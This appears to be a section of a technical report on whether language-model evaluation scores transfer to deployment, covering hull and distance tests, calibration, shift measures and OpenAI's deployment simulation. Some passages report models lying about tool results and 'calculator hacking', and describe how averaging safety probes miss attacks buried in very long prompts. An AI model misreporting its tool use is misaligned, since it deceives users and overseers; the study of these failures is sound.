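Even with more items than coordinates, a new item can be very unlikely to fall inside the items' convex hull. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

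Balestriero and colleagues also tested real data. They randomly selected some of the 512 numbers that an image classifier computes for each picture, then checked whether test images from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 10 of these numbers, 90% of the test images did. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They answer the objection that real images vary in only a few ways by pointing out that a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions. The relevant number, they argue, is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the whole curve.

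Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry but argues that the hull should be computed in a different space. If the data lie along a curve, a new point on the curve midway between two training points is off the straight segment joining them, and so outside their hull. If we unroll the curve into a straight line, the new point lies between the two training points, and so inside their hull.

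Bonnasse-Gahot unrolled the features of several small image classifiers with autoencoders, networks that compress their input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Four to eight numbers, down from the layer's 128 units, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet the similar view that interpolation often means interpolating along the curved surface on which the data lie.

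The reply preserves the idea of interpolation, but the test's result then depends partly on how many dimensions the analyst chooses for the compressed space. As the number of dimensions rises, a smaller share of images falls inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that accuracy was more strongly related to closeness to training images than to hull membership. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) had already reported that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the training hull, but not far outside.

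In all these experiments, the test images come from the same collections as the training images, so nothing has shifted. Yet the hull test flags almost every test image in the full feature space, while the classifiers still perform well. This is strong evidence against using the hull of raw hidden states to show that an evaluation score fails to transfer.

### Detecting unusual inputs

Mahalanobis distance has had more success than the hull. According to Kim and Yoon, the standard detector for neural networks comes from a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the last-layer features of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean. Analysts typically set the cutoff so that 95% of held-out familiar inputs pass. Ren and colleagues later adjusted the distance by comparing it with the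 distance to a global reference distribution. In their 2022 study of conditional language models, mentioned earlier, they applied Mahalanobis distance to text.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that a random unusual input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score familiar inputs higher than unusual ones.

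*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Distance from the safe texts had an AUROC of 0.733 when measured as ordinary Euclidean distance and 0.944 when measured as Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data. But the safe texts came from a collection of instructions for AI assistants, so a detector might partly be recognising a text's source rather than its toxicity.

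Ganguly and colleagues also show that the safe texts form a thin shell around their mean, with hardly any close to it. A text exactly at the mean would be highly unusual, but its distance would be zero, so it would pass any upper cutoff. Leverage has the same problem in the example with 500 features. New inputs have leverages of about 1.0, give or take 0.09, so a leverage of 0.5 would be extraordinary, but no rule in the table would flag it.

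Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found that low distances were misleading on some real text. The study used nine features to summarise how a small language model's hidden states change from layer to layer, then measured each text's Mahalanobis distance from a set of 200 to 250 normal examples. On held-out social-media posts, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444 for hate speech, so hateful posts tended to be closer to the normal examples than normal posts were. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information about hate speech.

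The cause is visible in an identity. For any group of inputs,

average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre,

with everything measured in units set by the reference data. In the hate-speech test, the hateful posts' centre was farther from the reference, which added 0.38 to their average squared distance compared with the normal posts. Their spread was smaller, which subtracted 2.08.

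The same could happen to the contract company. Suppose it records 20 uncorrelated features, so the test contracts have an average squared distance of about 20. Its customers' contracts are centred two standard deviations away on one feature, which adds 4 to their average squared distance. But their standard deviation on every feature is half that of the test contracts, so their spread adds only 20 × 0.25, or 5, for a total of 9. A distance cutoff would flag fewer customers' contracts than test contracts, despite the large shift.

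Saghir fixed the method in advance for two further tests and found reversals in both, with AUROCs of 0.467 for toxic comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. But distance ranked spam correctly, and in ten other comparisons it did better than chance in five and was inconclusive in the other five. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

The study also shows that text length can inflate a detector's apparent performance. One score detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared spam with normal messages of similar length.

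### Predicting wrong answers

All these experiments test whether a score separates one kind of text from another. The contract company cares more about whether the answer is wrong, which far fewer experiments test directly.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) provide a partial precedent for applying the cutoffs to language-model features. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They then fitted detectors to the models' activations on easy questions that called for correct answers, and tested them on harder questions with names from both groups. No detector worked across all models and tasks. On non-arithmetic questions, the average AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

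The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so we can separate unusual processing from error. One detector combined Mahalanobis distance with information from unlabelled test prompts. For Llama, its average AUROC was 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method agree and 0.77 where they disagree, so it was no better at detecting the faulty rule when the rule gave a wrong answer. An owner who treated its flags as errors would have counted many correct answers as failures.

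Distance can predict errors quite well if the analyst measures it from responses known to be correct. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, generated 1,000 variations of each of 100 maths problems by changing names and numbers, and did the same for finance and engineering problems. For each response, they averaged the model's hidden states and computed the Mahalanobis distance of that average from 200 correct responses to other variations of the same problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong response had a larger distance than a correct one 74 to 80% of the time.

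Measures computed from the prompt alone did much worse. The model's perplexity on the prompt, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, separated right from wrong only 49 to 54% of the time. The main comparison does not include a Mahalanobis distance for prompts, so it doesn't show how well leverage would have done. Even for responses, the hidden states added little over counting how many words or word fragments would have to change to turn a response into one of the correct ones, which separated right from wrong 70 to 78% of the time.

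This method requires graded answers to nearly identical problems, which the contract company doesn't have for unfamiliar prompts. Labels also help when the analyst has only the prompt. Di Cicco's probe, for example, uses them to learn which directions in the hidden state accompany failure. Leverage treats every direction alike after adjusting for spread, so it cannot distinguish an unusually easy contract from an unusually hard one.

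### Predictive variance in the last layer

Predictive variance has a direct counterpart in neural networks. A network's last layer is a linear regression on the features that earlier layers compute. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, replace the single set of weights in that layer with a probability distribution, whose covariance matrix is S. For an input with features φ, the prediction in a regression then has variance

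φ'Sφ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If the prior distribution of the weights is Gaussian with variance τ², and the features are fixed, Bayes' rule gives S = σ²(X'X + λI)^-1, with λ = σ²/τ². The term φ'Sφ is therefore exactly σ² times the ridge leverage of φ. The prior variance also gives λ a meaning, since a smaller λ corresponds to a prior that allows larger weights.

Harrison and colleagues approximate S during training, or afterwards, with the rest of the network frozen. They report that their method beats the baselines on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, in both regression and classification. Calibration means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

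An analyst would have to train a Bayesian last layer to predict scores from the evaluation items' hidden states for its variance to refer to the evaluation set rather than the network's training examples. The problem with pass/fail outcomes would also remain. For the 300-page lease in the earlier example, averaging over the uncertainty in the logit lowers the predicted chance of success only from 99.75% to about 99.3%.

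Researchers disagree about how much uncertainty the last layer captures. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) objects that last-layer methods treat the features as certain. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested this objection by comparing last-layer variance with a version that allows for uncertainty in all the network's parameters. The two versions performed about equally well on regression, classification and language tasks, and the last-layer version required much less computation. The survey cites 2020 experiments by Brosse and colleagues as evidence that last-layer methods recover only part of the benefit of fuller methods, while Wilson and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing comparable performance.

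The new comparison is more direct evidence, but if the network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar prompt to nearly the same features, no calculation on those features can separate them. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, argue that LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, encourages this. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and the resulting changes often act mainly along a single direction, so different inputs can end up with similar features.

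A low last-layer variance can mean either that a prompt is familiar or that the network has discarded what makes it unfamiliar. Xiang and colleagues prevent this collapse by forcing the added weights to use several perpendicular directions, and then use a Bayesian last layer. On two Llama models and six benchmarks, they report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

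Calibration tests bear more directly on wrong answers than detection tests do, because they compare stated confidence with actual accuracy. If confidence remained calibrated on customers' prompts, its average would equal the deployment score, and the owner could calculate the transfer gap without grading any answers. But in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), the best-calibrated method depended on the size of the shift, and identifying it required the correct answers. After small shifts, between sets of science questions, an uncertainty estimate added after training was the best calibrated. After larger shifts, to subjects such as law and health, a method that built uncertainty into training was better calibrated in three of four subjects.

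### Probes on long prompts to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on inputs much longer than their training data. The probes use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, and made the long test prompts by inserting requests into large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words and word fragments).

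| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

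The simplest probe caught 86% of short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, because it averages scores over the whole prompt. If an attack takes up 200 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it gets 1/4,500 of the weight in the average, and the harmless code gets the rest. Taking the highest score over short stretches of text largely solves the problem, without the 22-fold increase in cost that came with training on long prompts.

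A cutoff on length would have flagged every long prompt, correctly for attacks. But on harmless prompts, the simplest probe made fewer mistakes on long ones, misclassifying 0.5% as attacks compared with about 1% of short ones. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, the probe's overall accuracy on long prompts could have been very high even though it missed almost every attack.

Leverage might not have revealed the failure. Kramár and colleagues report error rates rather than leverage, but an average over 900,000 tokens of code varies less from prompt to prompt than an average over a few hundred tokens. As with the hateful posts, a smaller spread can keep distances low. Whether it did here depends on how far the long prompts' average activations were from those of the short prompts.

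### A missing experiment

No published study seems to have computed leverage cutoffs from an evaluation set, applied them to real deployment prompts, and checked whether the model did worse on the flagged ones. The closest work is *MixEval* (2024), which compares questions in language-model benchmarks with collections of real user queries. It samples up to 1,000 queries from each source and plots their embeddings on a two-dimensional map. The map shows which topics the benchmarks cover, which is evidence about claim 1.

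Such maps can also make queries look closer to the benchmark questions than they are. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and mapped them into two dimensions with eight common methods. The maps did not preserve which points lay outside the hull, and many corners appeared to be surrounded by others. A user's query that appears among benchmark questions on a map may likewise be far from all of them in the full embedding.

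The missing experiment would be inexpensive for a company that keeps its customers' prompts and the model's answers. An analyst would fit the leverage on part of the evaluation set and calibrate the cutoff on the rest. Lawyers would then grade random samples of answers to flagged and unflagged prompts, without knowing which prompts had been flagged.

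## Whether the size of a shift predicts the loss in performance

The cutoffs discussed so far flag single inputs, but the transfer gap concerns deployment inputs as a whole. An analyst can instead measure how much the whole evaluation set differs from all deployment traffic. If the size of that difference predicted the loss in performance, the contract company could estimate its gap from the prompts alone.

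### 192 pairings of real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum, in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, ran a large experiment of this kind. They used WildChat, a public collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024, as a stand-in for production traffic. They kept 479,000 English prompts with the models' responses and split them in three ways:

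- by time, into 12 equal periods that they call months
- by user group, according to how early people first appeared in the data and how many prompts a day they sent
- by place, using nine cities, states and regions such as Tokyo and California

Each of the 192 pairings combines training prompts from one part of the data with test prompts from another, such as Tokyo and California. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They compared each with a matching model, fine-tuned on prompts from the same part of the data as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the matching model won.

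Their main measure of shift is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues designed in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. Computing it takes four steps.

1. Compute embeddings for 1,000 prompts from each set, and sort all of them into clusters.
2. Record the share of each set that falls in each cluster. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
3. For every λ between 0 and 1, form the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from R, Σ P_i log(P_i/R_i), and likewise that of Q from R. Both are zero if P and Q are the same.
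4. Turn each divergence into a number between 0 and 1 with exp(−c × divergence), where c is a constant. Plot the resulting pairs for all λ, and take the area under the curve.

Identical lists score 1. Two sets with no cluster in common score about 0.004 when c has its usual value of 5. Random splits of WildChat averaged 0.96. The table gives the results for the other splits, averaged over the three base models.

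| Split | Pairings | Average MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum describe the overall average loss rate of 73% as a large performance drop. But a loss rate is the share of comparisons lost, so it doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42% of comparisons, so a 44% loss rate is only a slight disadvantage.

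In the time splits, MAUVE falls and the loss rate rises as the lag between training and test prompts grows. One pair of places, Tokyo and California, fits the same pattern. Their prompts were unusually similar (MAUVE 0.54), and the models trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of their comparisons on California's, instead of the usual 88%.

Across the three kinds of split, however, MAUVE does not correctly rank the loss rates. User groups differ least from each other by this measure, yet their loss rate is about twice that of the time splits. The Tokyo–California pairing has the same MAUVE as the average time split, but its loss rate is 77%, compared with 44% for the time splits. The study also used measures based on shared phrases, on how typical the new prompts are of the old ones, and on how improbable the new prompts are under the fine-tuned model. All of these also rank user groups as the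 smallest shift and places as the largest.

The design explains part of the mismatch. In the time splits, the matching model trained on prompts from every month up to and including the test month. If the test prompts come from month 5 and the other model trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the matching model's training prompts also come from months 0 to 2. Two such models should give similar answers, which keeps the loss rate down. The overlap shrinks as the lag grows, so the loss rate could rise with the lag partly for that reason.

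The comparison is fairer for user groups and places because the two models trained on prompts from entirely different groups or places. MAUVE drops from 0.61 to 0.05, more than half its range, while the loss rate rises by one percentage point.

Some of the heavy losses between user groups may come from repeated templates. Seegmiller and Preum found that people who sent many prompts often reused one template with small changes. The researchers kept test prompts out of the matching model's training data, but close variants could have remained. They also report no loss rate for random splits, which would show how much of the loss is unrelated to shift. They acknowledge that relying on a language model as judge is a limitation.

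The main limitation for the contract company is that the experiment shifts the training data, not an evaluation set. It compares two models on the same prompts, whereas the transfer gap compares one model's scores on two sets of prompts. A model trained on prompts from Paris might lose nearly every comparison on Moscow's prompts and still answer them as well as it answers those from Paris. Because every user group and place takes a turn as both the training set and the test set, the figures of 87% and 88% measure the advantage of training on prompts from the group or place being tested. A company therefore can't convert a MAUVE score between its test questions and its customers' prompts into a number of points lost.

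### Estimates from the model's confidence

MAUVE compares prompts without using the model's answers. Other methods estimate the deployment score from the model's outputs, usually from its confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer). *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume covariate shift.

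A simple way to estimate the deployment score is to subtract the fall in average confidence from the test score. If the contract model's average confidence is 92% on the test and 86% on customers' prompts, the estimated deployment score is 90% minus 6 points, or 84%. This assumes accuracy falls exactly as much as confidence does. If the company had grades from several earlier shifts, it could instead fit a line relating the fall in confidence to the fall in accuracy.

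Garg and colleagues tested whether such a line carries over to a different kind of shift. They trained a classifier on photographs of animals, fitted the line to shifted photographs of the same subtypes, and then applied the line to subtypes the classifier had never seen. The fitted line reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 24 to 13 percentage points, which is still more than four times the contract owner's margin. Their own method, average thresholded confidence, was off by 10 points without a fitted line.

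To use that method, the analyst first sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test items below it equals the model's error rate on the test. The share of deployment inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate in deployment. The contract model got 100 of 1,000 test questions wrong, so the threshold lies just above the 100th lowest confidence. If 18% of customers' prompts fall below it, the estimated score in deployment is 82%.

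The method needs the number of items below the threshold to match the number that the model gets wrong, but they need not be the same items. Confident mistakes must therefore be as common as correct answers given with low confidence. The analyst sets the threshold so that this holds on the test and assumes that it still holds in deployment. Garg and colleagues prove that it does in a simple model where one feature reliably indicates the label, another merely correlates with it, and only the strength of that correlation changes. If the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in deployment, the estimate can be too high.

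The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of three methods after Garg and colleagues recalibrated the classifiers' confidence on the original data.

| Data and shift | Fall in confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
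| Animals, familiar subtypes | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method did best in every row, and its average error was below 3 points in the first three. But it was off by 11 to 18 points on new subtypes, which most resemble the unfamiliar prompts that a leverage cutoff is meant to find. An analyst without labels would not know which row applied to their data.

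A likely cause of such failures is a model that is confidently wrong. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained classifiers to tell human writing from machine writing in nine subject areas and tested them on a tenth. The classifiers labelled most of the human texts in the new area as machine-written, often with near certainty. A confidence threshold would count those high-confidence mistakes as correct.

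Confidence estimates for language models have similar problems. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a confidence measure based on agreement between a model's answers. When the calibration and test questions were in different groups of languages, the measure's calibration error was 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's raw probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Average confidence can differ from actual accuracy by as much as this error, so an accuracy estimate could still be off by 8 percentage points. One variant of the method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than raw probabilities when the area of mathematics changed.

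Li and Kamnitsas (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate confidence separately for each class and report more accurate estimates than earlier methods. In the earlier penalty-clause example, calibrating the yes and no answers separately on the test would put the estimated deployment score at about 86%, which is correct under covariate shift but about 10 points too low under label shift. Even with better calibration on the test, evaluators therefore still need to know which kind of shift occurred.

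### Disagreement between models

The disagreement column in the table comes from a method that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2021. The analyst trains two models on the same data with different random settings, then estimates the error rate as the share of unlabelled inputs on which their answers differ. If two versions of the contract model disagree on 18% of customers' prompts, the estimated score is again 82%.

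According to Garg and colleagues, the method needs models that are calibrated on the new data, and they seldom are. It also misses any error that both models share, much as the trees in the random forest for chemical reactions predicted the same wrong rate. On the Amazon reviews it was off by almost 18 points, while the other two methods were off by about 2. The method requires a second training run, which would be expensive for a large language model.

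Researchers have also used disagreement between classifiers to look for harmful shifts, meaning those that significantly reduce performance. In 2022, Ginsberg and colleagues trained additional classifiers to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it on the new inputs. If the additional classifiers can disagree with the original much more often on the new inputs than on held-out familiar ones, they classify the shift as harmful. As with King and Zeng's counterfactuals, this disagreement shows only that the familiar data do not determine the correct answers for the new inputs, and the original model may still be right about them.

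### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem almost exactly as the contract owner would. The filter tests whether a classifier's accuracy drops by no more than a margin m between a labelled test set and unlabelled user data.

1. For each item in a separate labelled set, compute 12 signals from the classifier's outputs, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two scores.
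2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals whether the classifier is right.
3. Use the regression to predict the chance of success on every test item and every user input, and average each group.
4. Run a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances. The null hypothesis is that the user average is more than m below the test average.

If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable", which supports claim 3. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", because the drop may be too large or the sample too small. The filter never returns a finding that a score fails to transfer, so an "inconclusive" result is not evidence for claim 4.

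Step 2 produces a score predictor whose features come from the model's outputs. Suppose it predicts an average of 90% on 1,000 test questions and 89% on 2,000 customers' prompts, and the individual predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points. With a margin of 3 points, the predicted drop of 1 point is about 3.4 standard errors below the limit, so the filter returns "suitable". But if the predictor is 5 points too optimistic about customers' prompts, their true score is 84% and the verdict is wrong. Collecting more ungraded prompts would make the wrong verdict look more certain, because it would shrink the standard error without correcting the predictor's bias.

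Pouget and colleagues state that without a limit on this calibration error, they can give no guarantee about false verdicts. If the errors are known, the analyst can correct the margin to

m' = m + Δ_test − Δ_user,

where each Δ is the average predicted success minus the true score. In the example, m' is 3 + 0 − 5, or −2 points. The filter would then return "suitable" only if the predicted average were significantly more than 2 points higher on customers' prompts than on the test. To estimate Δ_user, Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from users at regular intervals.

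Their experiments used no such correction and set m to zero. On satellite images from new years and regions, 92% of the filter's decisions were right, and it wrongly returned "suitable" in about 2% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. On microscope images of cells from new experiments, the figures were 97.5% and 3%. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, including unshifted ones, accuracy dropped by more than 3 points in 8,400 cases, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of them.

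This record is impressive, but the experiments are far from independent, because they come from only 46 sets of user data and three versions of one classifier, combined with many choices of labelled data. The only text dataset, of online comments, had no user data from outside the training distribution. The filter is also designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, while a contract model writes free text. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a 2025 thesis, leaves suitability filters for language models to future work.

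Other monitors for harmful shifts use some labels from deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a monitor that tracks a model's average loss over time using a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. In one experiment, a language model answers questions, and the prompts change partway through. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. The study compares this monitor with an earlier one by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses only the labelled inputs, and with another that uses only unlabelled ones.

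### Predicting success from what a question demands

A score predictor might work better on unfamiliar inputs if its features describe what makes a question hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using the 19 ratings described earlier. Eighteen of them cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the volume of work. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these demands, using scales from 0 to 5 or above.

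They then trained three predictors of success for each of 15 language models. One used the demand ratings, another used averaged word embeddings, and the last was a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random question the tested model got right above a random one the tested model got wrong. Calibration error, in percentage points, is in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

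| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |

All three predictors do well on familiar tasks, so testing them on held-out evaluation items would not reveal how differently they perform on a new benchmark. There, the embeddings do slightly worse than chance on average. Their AUROC for GPT-4o is 0.40, so they tend to rank questions it gets wrong above questions it gets right. The demand ratings keep much of their predictive power, probably because an unfamiliar law question and a familiar chemistry question can make similar demands.

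The demand ratings lose the most predictive power on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it falls from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which measures how well the predictions rank successes above failures, not the share of predictions that are correct.

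Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data, since some benchmarks combine demands in ways that the others don't, and few questions are extremely hard. Covering every combination of levels is impractical because there are 6^19 of them, about 600 trillion, according to the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026.

Leverage is well suited to testing this explanation. With 19 ratings, an intercept and 16,108 questions, the average leverage is only about 0.0012, and the problems of using thousands of hidden-state coordinates do not arise. An analyst could leave out one benchmark at a time, compute the leverage of its questions from the rest, and check whether the predictor's errors are larger where leverage is high. If so, leverage would help identify when the predictor is unreliable, although its predictions could be too high or too low.

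The contract owner needs an accurate average more than a good ranking. For GPT-4o, the calibration error of the demand-based predictor rises from 1.4 points on familiar tasks to 2.3 on new tasks and 5.8 on new benchmarks. With an error of 5.8 points, she could miss a gap well beyond her 3-point margin, or see one where none exists.

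## What deployed systems show

Most of the studies so far used public datasets as stand-ins for deployment. In 2026, AI companies began publishing comparisons between their tests and real traffic. Most of these measure how often a model does something unwanted, such as lying about what a tool returned, rather than how often it answers correctly.

The rates are so low that a margin in percentage points can miss large forecast errors. If a developer forecasts 1.7 bad replies per 100,000 and users receive 35.2, the share of acceptable replies is 99.965% instead of 99.998%. That gap of 0.03 points is far inside the contract owner's 3-point margin, although the behaviour is 21 times as common as forecast. The studies therefore report errors as ratios. Those ratios may not apply to a capability score like the contract model's 90%, but the same causes of error, such as different software around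 the model, could change that score too.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, test a method called deployment simulation. It reuses conversations that people had with an earlier model.

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Generate the next reply with the new model.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
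4. Apply a fixed grader for each known kind. The share of replies it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare.

The evaluation set is a random sample of recent deployment inputs, so its prompts can differ from those in deployment only as much as traffic changes between model releases.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of behaviour. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attachments. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories in GPT-5.4. The forecasts come from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

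| Behaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

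Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any prompt. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's advantage narrows to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

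A failure rate on selected prompts also need not match the rate in production. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the challenging prompts, about 60 times its rate in production. It had no failures on the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but in production it failed in that category 11.4 times per 100,000 replies.

A simpler method is to forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it beat the forecast in 8. But the study's preregistered main test averages a measure of how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, and on that test the simulation did no better than the no-change forecast (p = 0.66).

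A few common behaviours largely determine this average. Fabricated facts count heavily against the simulation, and lying about tools counts almost as heavily in its favour. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would come out ahead overall on the published figures. The result is therefore weak evidence against the method, but because of it an owner cannot assume that a realistic simulation will beat last year's figure.

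The study also makes one claim in the form of a certificate, which limits the chance that an audit missed a common new kind of misbehaviour. The audit covered roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies from real traffic and found no new kinds. A kind that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies should appear about 20 times in such a sample, and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds, and the audit catches every kind that appears ten times or more, the chance of missing any kind at least this common is at most 5%. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is thin because it comes from a single known case, the appearance of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

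### Same prompts, different results

The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, at 1.7 per 100,000 against an observed 35.2. To find out why such errors arise, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after release, this time on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Any forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast / observed = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / observed).

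The forecast and the rerun use the same model and the same simulated environment, so the first factor measures the effect of the change in prompts. The rerun and the observed rate use prompts from the same traffic, so the second factor measures how far the simulated environment differs from production. The factors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the prompts can explain at most that much of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one that serves users, and they have since corrected it. Tools are a harder problem, because the result of a web search or file edit depends on things outside the conversation.

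In this report's terms, the first factor reflects covariate shift and the second reflects conditional shift. No calculation on the prompts, including a leverage cutoff, a hull or a MAUVE score, could detect the second factor, because the two sets of prompts differ only by sampling noise.

The contract company could easily have this problem. Suppose it sends whole contracts to the model during the test, but the app its customers use cuts off every document after 50 pages. If the company computes leverage from the files that customers uploaded, a 60-page lease may have ordinary leverage even though the model never receives its last ten pages.

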